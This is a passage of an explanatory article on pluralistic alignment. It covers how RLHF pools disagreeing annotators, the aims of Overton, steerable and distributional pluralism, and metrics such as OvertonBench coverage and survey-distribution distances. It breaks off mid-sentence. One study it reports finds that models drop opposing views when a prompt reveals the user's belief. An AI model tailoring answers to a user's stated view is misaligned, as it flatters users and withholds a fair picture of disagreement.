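# Measuring Whose Preferences an AI Model Serves When People Disagree

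## What does it mean for a model to serve people who disagree?

A large language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. After its first stage of training, it reproduces the patterns in its source text, including harmful ones. Developers therefore tune it further on the judgments of people who compare its answers and mark the ones they prefer. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works well where people mostly agree about what a good answer is, but on many questions they disagree, and a model tuned on their pooled judgments may suit some of them much better than others. Older methods averaged people's judgments together, whereas research on pluralistic alignment treats their disagreement as part of what a model should get right.

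### How RLHF handles a split vote

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, people called annotators rank several answers to the same prompt. Second, if more than one annotator ranked the same answers, developers combine their rankings. Third, they use the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like any answer, including answers no annotator saw. Fourth, they tune the language model to make answers with a high predicted reward more likely.

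The usual bridge from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry formula. It assigns each answer a number r, its reward, and turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers use the formula to look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

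Suppose a user asks whether to repay a student loan early or invest the money. Answer A gives a direct recommendation, and Answer B gives the same one with caveats about interest rates and job security. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. The best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, because the formula returns 60% at that gap.

At this point, the reward model has kept the proportion of choices but not who made them. The gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 annotators were alike and each picked A six times in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard RLHF adopts this second reading, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one common truth. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the term "mythical user"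 for the person whom the fitted rewards describe.

Tuning can then turn the slight lean into a strong one. In Halpern and colleagues' idealized version, tuning multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how hard the developer pushes towards high reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. The result also depends on the original probabilities. If the original model gave A only 20% of the time, β = 1 raises that to just 27%, so the majority's favourite is still the less common answer.

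*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this dependence on the original model persists even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. It also shows that without a penalty for moving away from the original model, a 51 to 49 split in preferences is enough to make the trained model give the majority's answer every time. The paper calls the extreme case preference collapse.

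Many developers discard the proportion even earlier, by taking the majority vote on each comparison before fitting anything. A prompt that split annotators 60–40 then looks the same as a unanimous one. Keeping every individual vote does not clearly solve this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on majority votes and others on individual votes, and both kinds separated the two answers about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Skipping the reward model, as a popular variant called direct preference optimization does, doesn't help either, because it learns from the same pooled comparisons.

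The harm is small for one prompt about a loan. But the same person can be in the minority on directness, formality and level of detail at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that the model then fits that person badly on all three.

### Disagreement, ambiguity and error

Training should preserve some splits in people's votes but not others. A 60–40 vote could mean that people want different things, that they read the question differently, or that many of them clicked without much thought.

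Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets of paired answers and excluded pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Annotators still diverged on 39% of all pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to identify the causes. Length was the most frequent, at 38% and 44% of divided pairs, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Prompts that left the task open accounted for about a fifth in each dataset. So most of this disagreement is real, but much of it concerns taste in writing rather than moral or political values. The amount of disagreement over values depends on the prompts. Disputes over how a model should refuse a request made up 20% of the divided pairs in one dataset and none in the other.

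Careless or empty judgments are also easy to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

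This kind of noise does not cancel out. The less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. But leaving them out may be wrong. Someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will almost automatically look consistent, so excluding inconsistent annotators may remove lenient people along with careless ones.

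Ambiguity is harder to detect, because a person can misread a question the same way every time. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, asking each annotator twice will not reveal the difference. To find it, researchers have to interview annotators or compare how groups respond across many items.

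Sometimes more than one answer is correct. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three candidate answers won a majority. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The study does show that a yes-or-no format lets several answers pass, whereas a forced choice records only one.

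Annotation researchers took decades to treat disagreement as information, a history that Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace in *Beyond Consensus*. Models from 1979 onwards assumed one hidden true label per item and attributed every deviation to the annotator's unreliability. By 2015 critics were questioning whether a single truth existed for many items. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Later systems kept each annotator's labels and learned to predict them separately. There is evidence that these individual patterns are stable. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced much of the disagreement to lasting tendencies of particular annotators and to pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed.

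### Three aims that come apart

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named three possible aims for a model faced with real disagreement, and the field still uses them.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model represents the whole range of reasonable views. The set of reasonable views on a question is its Overton window, a term from political science. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population hold it.
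- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully follows a stated perspective, such as a philosophy, a culture or a set of priorities.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as people in some population give it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free areas. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

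A paragraph that fairly explains all three positions meets the first aim. A model that returns that paragraph every time fails the third, because its answers are not split among the positions in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. A model that argues for one position each time, chosen at random in those proportions, meets the third aim. But each user then sees only one side, and a fifth of them see only the case for leaving traffic alone. A user might also ask for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first. A good reply would follow that priority throughout and might never mention the other views. It would score badly for range, as it should, because the user did not want range.

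Each aim can also go wrong when a model follows it too literally. Sorensen and colleagues warn that covering every view can create false balance, that steering towards a broad group can reduce its members to a stereotype, and that matching frequencies means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them. The right aim depends on the use. Someone simulating a survey needs to know how common each view is, while someone weighing a decision is probably better off seeing the range of views.

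### Whose judgments define success

If the car-free example had used shopkeepers or people under 30 instead of residents, the 50, 30 and 20 would change, and the list of reasonable positions might change too. A measure's reference population is the group of people whose judgments define success for it. A claim that a model "represents people's views" has no definite meaning until someone names that population.

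Naming a country is often not enough to specify whose preferences a model should serve. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth by the pollster Merdeka Center. The national sample split 49% to 48% on whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera (the official category for Malays and other indigenous peoples) or to treat all races and religions equally. But 73% of Malay respondents favoured the privileges, and 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. A model that reproduced the nearly even national split would therefore not reflect the views of either group.

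Even larger errors can cancel. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions is wrong about each by 60 percentage points, but its overall figure of 50% is correct. Measuring smaller groups separately would reveal such errors, but each subdivision leaves fewer respondents to estimate from, which limits how finely anyone can check.

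Researchers often leave the reference population vague. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both one of the three aims and an empirically grounded reference population. Some of the others pursue related goals, such as fitting a model to one individual, so not all of these omissions are due to carelessness.

Even a clearly defined reference population establishes only what people think. Whether their opinion should determine the model's behaviour is a separate question, and Coyne's distinction between three roles for annotators helps keep the two apart. Annotators may serve as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, meaning that their verdict binds the designers because of who the annotators are,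 much as a legislature's vote does.

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, falls under extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators for agreement with themselves. This approach is coherent, but nobody could present the result as the public's choice. For authority, Coyne requires at least that the developer select annotators randomly or representatively and be willing to accept their decision.

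The distinction also affects quality control. Checking for high agreement between annotators is sensible if they are all tracking the designers' wishes or a matter of fact. If they are meant to represent a divided public, the same check penalizes them for reporting the disagreement they were chosen to represent. And a perfect match to the car-free survey would be good evidence about residents' opinions, but it would not give the 50% any right to decide what the other half hears.

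### Five families of measures

The student-loan example shows that none of the three aims is the same as satisfying people. A model that always gives answer A satisfies the 60% of users who prefer A and never the other 40%. A model that randomly gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52% of users on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but those who prefer B now get it 40% of the time. The second model is worse on average satisfaction but better on matching frequencies and on the treatment of the worst-served group. Both calculations assume that everyone cares equally. If those who prefer B care much more, always giving B could produce the highest average utility, where utility is a number for how much an answer is worth to one person.

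Researchers have proposed measures for each of these concerns, and they fall into five families.

| Family | Input | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of viewpoints | An answer, and a reference set of views | The answer represents most of the views in the set, whether common or rare |
| Match to survey opinion | How often the model and the reference population give each answer | The model's answers occur in about the same proportions as people's; where researchers report a distance instead, low is good |
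| Ratings by group | Ratings or comparisons from people in known groups | Members of that group like the model's answers, judged against whatever else they saw |
| Worst-group satisfaction | Satisfaction scores, and a division of people into groups | Even the worst-served group is satisfied on average |
| Distortion | The best achievable average utility, and the average utility that a method delivers | High is bad: users on average get far less than they could; the ideal value is 1 |

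## How many of the views people hold does an answer represent?

Coverage is the share of the views in a reference set that an answer represents. To compute it, researchers need a list of the views people hold on a question and a way to test whether an answer represents each one. The car-free example included this list, but for real questions researchers have to find the views first. Coverage measures differ mainly in how researchers find the views and in who decides whether an answer represents them.

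### Asking the people who hold each view

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let the people who hold each view judge whether an answer represents it. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, they recruited 1,208 people in the United States who roughly matched the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party. These people judged the answers of eight models from 2024 and 2025 to 60 questions. Fifteen of the questions are political and come from Model Slant, a 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall that measured how partisan models' answers seem to people. The other 45 are about everyday values, on topics such as religion, parenting and cheating in relationships, and come from PRISM, a dataset of questions that people around the world asked language models.

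Each participant took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant:

1. wrote their own view in one to three sentences;
2. rated each model's answer from 1 to 5 for how far it represented that view;
3. voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers then grouped participants by their votes, using a version of the algorithm behind Polis, a platform for large online discussions. People who agree and disagree with the same statements share a cluster, whatever their age or party, and each cluster represents one view. The algorithm sets the number of clusters separately for each question. An answer covers a view if the people in that cluster rate it at least 4 on average.

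For one question, the plain and weighted formulas are:

Coverage = views that the answer covers / all views in the reference set

Weighted coverage = participants whose view the answer covers / all participants who answered

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions, and the weighted OvertonScore averages the weighted version.

One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. The votes produced six clusters. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: people who wanted stricter laws to reduce violence (about 61% of participants) and people who accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms (about 5%). Its plain coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six clusters.

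Two answers can score the same on the plain formula and very differently on the weighted one. In an example about carbon emissions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe three clusters of 49, 3 and 8 people. o4-mini's answer favored strict rules and covered only the 49 people who wanted them. The answer from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick favored a balanced approach and covered only the 3 people who wanted regulation weighed against economic growth. Both answers score 0.33 on the plain formula, but on the weighted one o4-mini's scores 0.82 and Llama 4's scores 0.05. Llama 4's answer has the lower weighted score, even though it may sound more inclusive, because a compromise is itself a position and few people in this sample held it.

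### How far the models fall short

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores on the plain measure ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, well above the 0.169 that a model would score by covering exactly one view per question. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score rises to 0.687. So on average, nearly a third of the views on a question were not represented in any model's answer well enough to satisfy the people who held them.

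The models' weighted scores averaged 0.48, below the 0.524 they would have scored by covering only the largest cluster on every question. Only DeepSeek V3 beat that baseline, at 0.530. So the models often failed to represent even the most common view.

Part of this failure may come from the cut-off at 4. Suppose 60% of the people who hold a view would rate an answer 5, and the other 40% would rate it 2. The paper's formal definition counts a view as covered when a majority of its holders feel represented, so this view should pass. In practice it fails, because the mean rating is only 3.8. A mediocre answer can also cover a small cluster by luck, but will rarely cover a large one. The answer in this example would pass 60% of the time if the sample included one holder of the view, but less than 20% of the time if it included 49.

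Many of the clusters are very small. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 clusters, at least 11 of which had only one member, judging from the published scores. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight clusters, for a plain score of 0.5, but those four made up under 7% of the participants, or about four people. One person's unusual pattern of votes doesn't show that a view has evidence behind it or wide support, so it can't establish that the view belongs in the Overton window.

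Poole-Dayan and colleagues defend the clusters by showing that people approved of 85% of the statements written by others in their own cluster, but only 49% of those written by people outside it. This is reasonable evidence that people in the larger clusters share a view, although some gap was bound to appear because the algorithm formed the clusters from those same votes. The test can't be applied to clusters of one, which have no other members.

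The distance from 0.4 to the maximum of 1.0 is also hard to interpret. One question had 19 clusters, and nobody has shown that a readable answer could earn a mean rating of 4 from all of them. The pooled figure of 0.687 is a more realistic reference point, but it combines eight answers, and a single answer might not be able to match it.

### Why the rankings reverse

DeepSeek V3 has the highest overall score, but on the plain measure its lead over the average model could be due to chance. Only Gemma 3, which scores lowest, differs reliably from the average. The results are more complicated when the questions are split by source. The last column of this table gives scores from an LLM judge used in place of human raters.

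| Model | Political questions | Everyday values | Political questions, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.224 |

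o4-mini comes first on political questions and second to last on everyday values. DeepSeek V3 goes from last to first. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions. OvertonBench has three everyday questions for each political one, which favours DeepSeek V3. With equal weight on the two sets, o4-mini would rise from fifth place to first and DeepSeek V3 would drop to fourth. A pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and political questions only, had also put o4-mini first.

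The political questions produced more clusters, 9.6 on average against 7.1. That probably helps explain why every model scores lower on them, but not why the models' ranking changes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that representing a range of views is not a single ability and depends on the topic. They may be right, but with only 15 political questions, a few results can also decide the order. On the weighted measure, o4-mini leads the runner-up by 0.54 to 0.40 on political questions, and two questions, on gun control and carbon emissions, account for about two thirds of that lead. In both cases o4-mini satisfied one very large cluster that the runner-up did not. At least on carbon emissions, it did so by arguing for what most participants already wanted rather than by representing a range of views.

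### Coverage and political neutrality

Answers that represent more views may seem less politically neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with neutrality for the seven models and 15 questions that their benchmark shares with Model Slant, in which people compared pairs of answers and judged which way they leaned. All seven models leaned towards the Democrats to some degree, and those with higher coverage tended to lean more. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, and the paper describes a potential trade-off between the two.

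Seven models are too few to establish a relationship between coverage and slant. A correlation of −0.41 in a sample that small is compatible with true values from about −0.89 to +0.50. The paper also reports a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.24, which means that the model with higher coverage was more slanted in 13 of the 21 possible pairs and less slanted in 8.

The result does fit the idea that coverage and neutrality are different. A vague, centrist answer can seem neutral while representing almost nobody's view. o4-mini's answer on carbon emissions had a high weighted score because it took a side. But this doesn't mean that adding views to an answer makes it look biased.

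In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) defined a neutral answer as one that wins the highest possible approval from both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that gave one paragraph to each side scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side. People rated answers that argued for their own side only slightly higher, at about 0.75. Ratings of approval, fairness, lack of bias and inclusion of the rater's own view also rose and fell together. When an issue has two sides, then, an answer can usually represent both and seem fair to both. It is not yet known whether this extends to the six or more clusters that OvertonBench typically finds.

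Stray and colleagues also object that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though adding one group's view may put off another group. This is true of the formula if everything else stays the same, but OvertonBench relies on people's ratings, which can fall. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-sided answer than for one that argued only their side. If including the other side also makes people feel less represented, adding a view could lower a cluster's rating from above 4 to below it.

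### Replacing the raters with a language model

Testing a new model on OvertonBench means paying hundreds of people to read its answers, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried using an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the political questions. The judge predicted how a participant would rate an answer, based on the view that person had written and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question.

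The judge's predictions missed the true rating by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for a prediction that averages the person's ratings of the other seven answers. That average contains no information about the answer in question, but it works fairly well because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. A judge that barely improves on it may capture a lot about the raters but little about which model represents them better.

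The paper nevertheless reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human ones. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The two political columns in the table above have a correlation of only about 0.26. This comes from Spearman's formula for eight items, 1 − (6 × 62)/(8 × 63), where 62 is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68.

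The two figures differ because they measure different things. To get the 0.88, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time, recalculated all eight scores, and compared the new order with the original. Seven of the eight models kept their human ratings in every comparison, so the two orders were bound to be similar. Repeating the exercise with the scores in the table gives an average of about 0.89. But a judge that put each model in a random place among the other seven would still average 0.84, so the reported 0.88 is only slightly better than guessing.

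The one-at-a-time test resembles the real task of placing a new model among others that people have already rated. The judge puts a model about two places away from where people put it, while random placement would be off by 2.6. The judge is somewhat more useful for rough screening. If a developer kept its top four of the eight models, three would also be in the human top four, compared with two by chance.

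Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the judge to score three newer models, placing Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 near the top and Gemini 3 Pro last. These placements are uncertain because the judge's score for a model was off by 0.05 on average and by 0.10 for Claude, while the human scores of all eight models span only 0.14. Other researchers have nevertheless begun to use the method. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used an LLM judge and a modified version of the prompt to score models trained to present more views.

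### Validity

Participants in OvertonBench say whether an answer represents their own view. Nobody checks whether the answer also contains views that no one holds. An answer could invent several positions, present them alongside the real ones and lose nothing, as long as the real holders still felt represented. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that coverage needs a second measure beside it, validity. If H is the set of views that people hold or find defensible, and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then:

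Coverage = number of views in both M and H / number of views in H

Validity = number of views in both M and H / number of views in M

Suppose residents hold three positions on car-free streets. An answer presents all three, plus two that no resident supports, a ban on private cars and a toll on every street. Its coverage is 3/3, or 1, and its validity is 3/5, or 0.6. An answer that argued only for a broad expansion of car-free streets would have a coverage of 1/3 and a validity of 1. Reporting both numbers makes it harder to raise a score by listing every possible position. Both numbers depend on a rule for when two wordings express the same view, because otherwise paraphrases would count as separate views.

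Validity also depends on how complete the reference set is. With 60 respondents, a view that 2% of the population holds will be missing from the sample about 30% of the time. An answer that included this view would then lose validity even though some people do hold it. Counting views that people find defensible, as well as those they hold, reduces this problem but requires someone to judge what is defensible.

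### Reading the views off public discussions

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measure both coverage and validity, which they call recall and precision. They built a dataset, WildSCOPE, from about 1,200 threads on three Reddit forums covering economics, politics and personal conflicts, rather than recruiting participants. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments in a thread into single opinions, groups similar opinions into clusters and summarizes each cluster. An LLM judge then decides which of these opinions the model's answer expresses.

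Since PluralEval needs no new ratings, researchers can easily test the same model under different conditions. Mundada and colleagues used it to show that models cover fewer views when the prompt reveals what the user believes, because they suppress opposing views. OvertonBench only tested answers to questions without added context, so it could not have detected this effect. The user's belief also affected how well models predicted other people's opinions. GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions from a thread on personal conflicts fell from 77% to 71% when the prompt stated a belief.

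PluralEval may count an opinion as represented even if the answer states it in terms that the people who hold it would reject. When Mundada and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on 100 pairs, half of which the judge had marked as matches, the two agreed 80% of the time. In most of the errors, the judge was too lenient and accepted opinions that shared a topic but differed in substance. The researchers argue that comparisons between models remain sound because this leniency applies to every model, but that holds only if all models are equally vague. A lenient judge gives more undeserved credit to a model that mentions many positions vaguely than to one that states a few precisely.

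A peer reviewer pointed out that nobody had checked whether people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The researchers replied that this would require raters who knew every view in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people only about their own view, which is probably its greatest strength. Another reviewer noted that part of the study pools the views from several answers to the same prompt, while a user normally sees only one answer.

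The reference population also differs, consisting of people who comment on three Reddit forums. These forums lean heavily male, and the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. Errors in splitting opinions would also change the reference set. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested whether language models can count the distinct opinions in a text and found that they tend to overestimate the number. A pipeline that made the same mistake would split one view into two and give it double weight.

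### Coverage when there is no list of views

For stories or creative ideas, it makes little sense to list "views" at all. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compare whole texts instead. They convert each text into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each human text, they measure the distance to its 15th-nearest human neighbour, and they take the median of these distances as the radius within which two texts count as similar. This gives a pair of measures:

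LLM coverage = human texts with a model text within the radius / all human texts

In-boundary rate = model texts with a human text within the radius / all model texts

These play roughly the roles of coverage and validity. In an example about uses for a rope, people suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, creating a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model matches three of the four human suggestions, so its coverage is 3/4. Two of its three suggestions match a human one, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3. The two human lasso suggestions count separately though they express one idea, so common ideas carry more weight, as in the weighted OvertonScore.

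Yang and colleagues' most useful addition is a human benchmark, which measures how much of the range of views in one human sample a second sample of the same size covers. They tested five fairly small open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on three tasks.

| Task | Models' coverage | People's coverage | Models' in-boundary rate | People's in-boundary rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
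| Lists of unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

People reach 0.89, so a target of 1.0 would be too strict even for a second group of humans. OvertonBench has no equivalent reference point. People also have a lower in-boundary rate than the models. Up to a tenth of genuine human writing falls outside the boundary that other human writing defines, so a model with a near-perfect rate may be producing only conventional text. The models' coverage was especially poor for human texts that lie far from the rest.

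Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, increases coverage but lowers the in-boundary rate. On the rope task, going from 0.3 to 1.0 changed average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 and the in-boundary rate from 0.97 to 0.92. Pooling the output of several models helped less with each added model, and the pool stayed below the human benchmark.

The exact numbers mean less if nearby texts aren't really alike. Two people and two LLM judges checked 600 pairs. On the rope task, they rated 77% of the pairs counted as matches clearly similar. For fan fiction, they found a clearly similar theme in 52% of the matches and similar events in only 32%. The numbers also depend on the radius. On fan fiction, the models' coverage is 36% of the human figure with a small radius and 70% with a large one, though it stays below the human figure at every radius tested.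 Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the models wrote complete short stories to order, while the human fan fiction came from a fan site and wasn't written in response to that prompt. This difference may explain why the models missed some of the human texts, such as those in fragmentary prose.

These figures also describe thousands of outputs taken together, whereas OvertonBench scores each answer separately. A model could do well on the first measure by telling each user a different story, but if it gave each user a different side of an argument, it could score badly on OvertonBench.

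Coverage doesn't measure how often each view appears, which also matters across many outputs. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, grouped the sentences of human book reviews into recurring points about each book, then looked for the same points in model-written reviews. With suitable prompts, some models came close to covering the full range, but they still raised the rarer points much less often than people did.

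## Do a model's answers match the spread of opinion found in surveys?

Researchers can use surveys to test directly whether a model gives each view about as often as people hold it, a match called distributional alignment. Because survey questions have fixed options, researchers can compare how often people and the model choose each one, without having to identify the views themselves or judge whether a text expresses them.

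### From survey answers to a target

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces a typical question from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The question asks what priority people would give to more federal spending on education if they were deciding how to improve life for future generations. The target distribution is the share of respondents who chose each answer: 53.8% for "a top priority", 34.0% for "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% for "a lower priority" and 3.9% for "should not be done".

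Researchers can compute a target for everyone in the survey or for one group, such as Republicans. Either target is an estimate. The share of respondents choosing each answer could differ if the question were worded differently or asked a year later, and in small groups chance alone can change it a lot.

The education question comes from OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 questions that Santurkar and colleagues drew from the Pew panel in 2023. They found that fine-tuned models leaned left in their political answers. The same year, Durmus and colleagues published GlobalOpinionQA, which uses the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey to compare models with people in many countries. They found that models put most of their probability on a few options, while people's answers were more spread out. The models in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still use the questions.

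### Getting a distribution out of a model

People's answers form a distribution because there are many people. With a single model, researchers have to construct one, and they do it in three ways:

- They read the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D just before it answers, and rescale them to sum to one.
- They ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers.
- They ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

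Option probabilities and repeated sampling should agree with enough samples, if the model replies with just a letter and the researchers leave its temperature at the standard setting. But samples are often small. With five samples per question, every share is a multiple of 20%, so the closest possible result to the 8.2% who called education spending a lower priority is 0%.

When a model states what percentage of people would choose each option, it is describing other people's opinions instead of answering the question itself, and its description may not match its behaviour. Results can also depend on details of the prompt, such as the order of the options.

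### Measuring the distance

Once researchers have two distributions, P for people and Q for the model, they need a number for how far apart they are. The simplest is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all options of |P − Q|

It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the distributions identical.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

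JS(P, Q) = ½ × sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/M)

It also runs from 0 to 1, but it reacts more strongly when an option that is rare in one distribution is common in the other. Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. Confusing "a top priority" with "should not be done" is a worse mistake than confusing it with "important", and the Wasserstein distance reflects this. To make one distribution match the other, it multiplies each share of answers that has to move by the number of steps it moves, then adds the results, using the set of moves that gives the smallest total.

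The shares for the education question round to 54%, 34%, 8% and 4%. One model might put "a top priority" 20 points too low and "important" 20 points too high. Another might make the same error on "a top priority" but add the 20 points to "should not be done".

| Model's shares (%) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 54, 8, 4 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| 34, 34, 8, 24 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 0.60 |

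Total variation is the same for both models, ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. The Wasserstein distance is 0.20 × 1 step = 0.20 for the model that favours "important" and 0.20 × 3 steps = 0.60 for the one that favours "should not be done". Jensen–Shannon divergence is also more than twice as large for the second model, but only because few people chose "should not be done", not because that option is at the far end of the scale.

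Many studies turn the Wasserstein distance into an alignment score by dividing it by the largest possible distance (here 3) and subtracting the result from 1. The two models then score 93% and 80%. These scores can look better than they are, because a model that gave each option 25%, without any information about opinion, would still score 71% on this question.

### Stated percentages come closest

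Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested how well five models could match the opinions of particular groups, such as Democrats or women. They chose 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA on which groups or countries disagreed. They also asked 346 people how likely they were to read well-known books, to see whether the results held for matters of taste.

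They replaced repeated sampling by asking each model to write a sequence of 30 answers, as if 30 members of the group were replying in turn. The table shows the average total variation distance (lower is better) for the three models they tested with every method.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| String of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
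| Option probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363. So option probabilities, the method both 2023 studies relied on, made these models look worse than an uninformed guess.

Ignorance of public opinion isn't the main reason the option probabilities are wrong, because they were also badly wrong when Meister and colleagues asked models to simulate a biased coin and told them the probability of heads. The models' stated percentages and strings of flips were much closer. Tuning can cause this kind of error by making a model overconfident in one answer. In the student-loan example, the strongly tuned model gave answer A 98% of the time while the annotators split 60–40, which is a total variation distance of 0.38.

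The strings of answers were 9% to 44% further from the true distribution than the stated percentages were, depending on the model. Some of this extra error comes from sampling, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If sampling error combines with the model's own error as independent errors do, it accounts for roughly half of the extra error for GPT-4 but less than a third for Anthropic's Opus, which had the most. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution of opinion better than they can simulate it. Models also did worse on book preferences than on political and cultural questions.

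Newer models still make sizeable errors. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, mostly by asking for percentages, and expressed accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth r respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a poll of r people picked at random:

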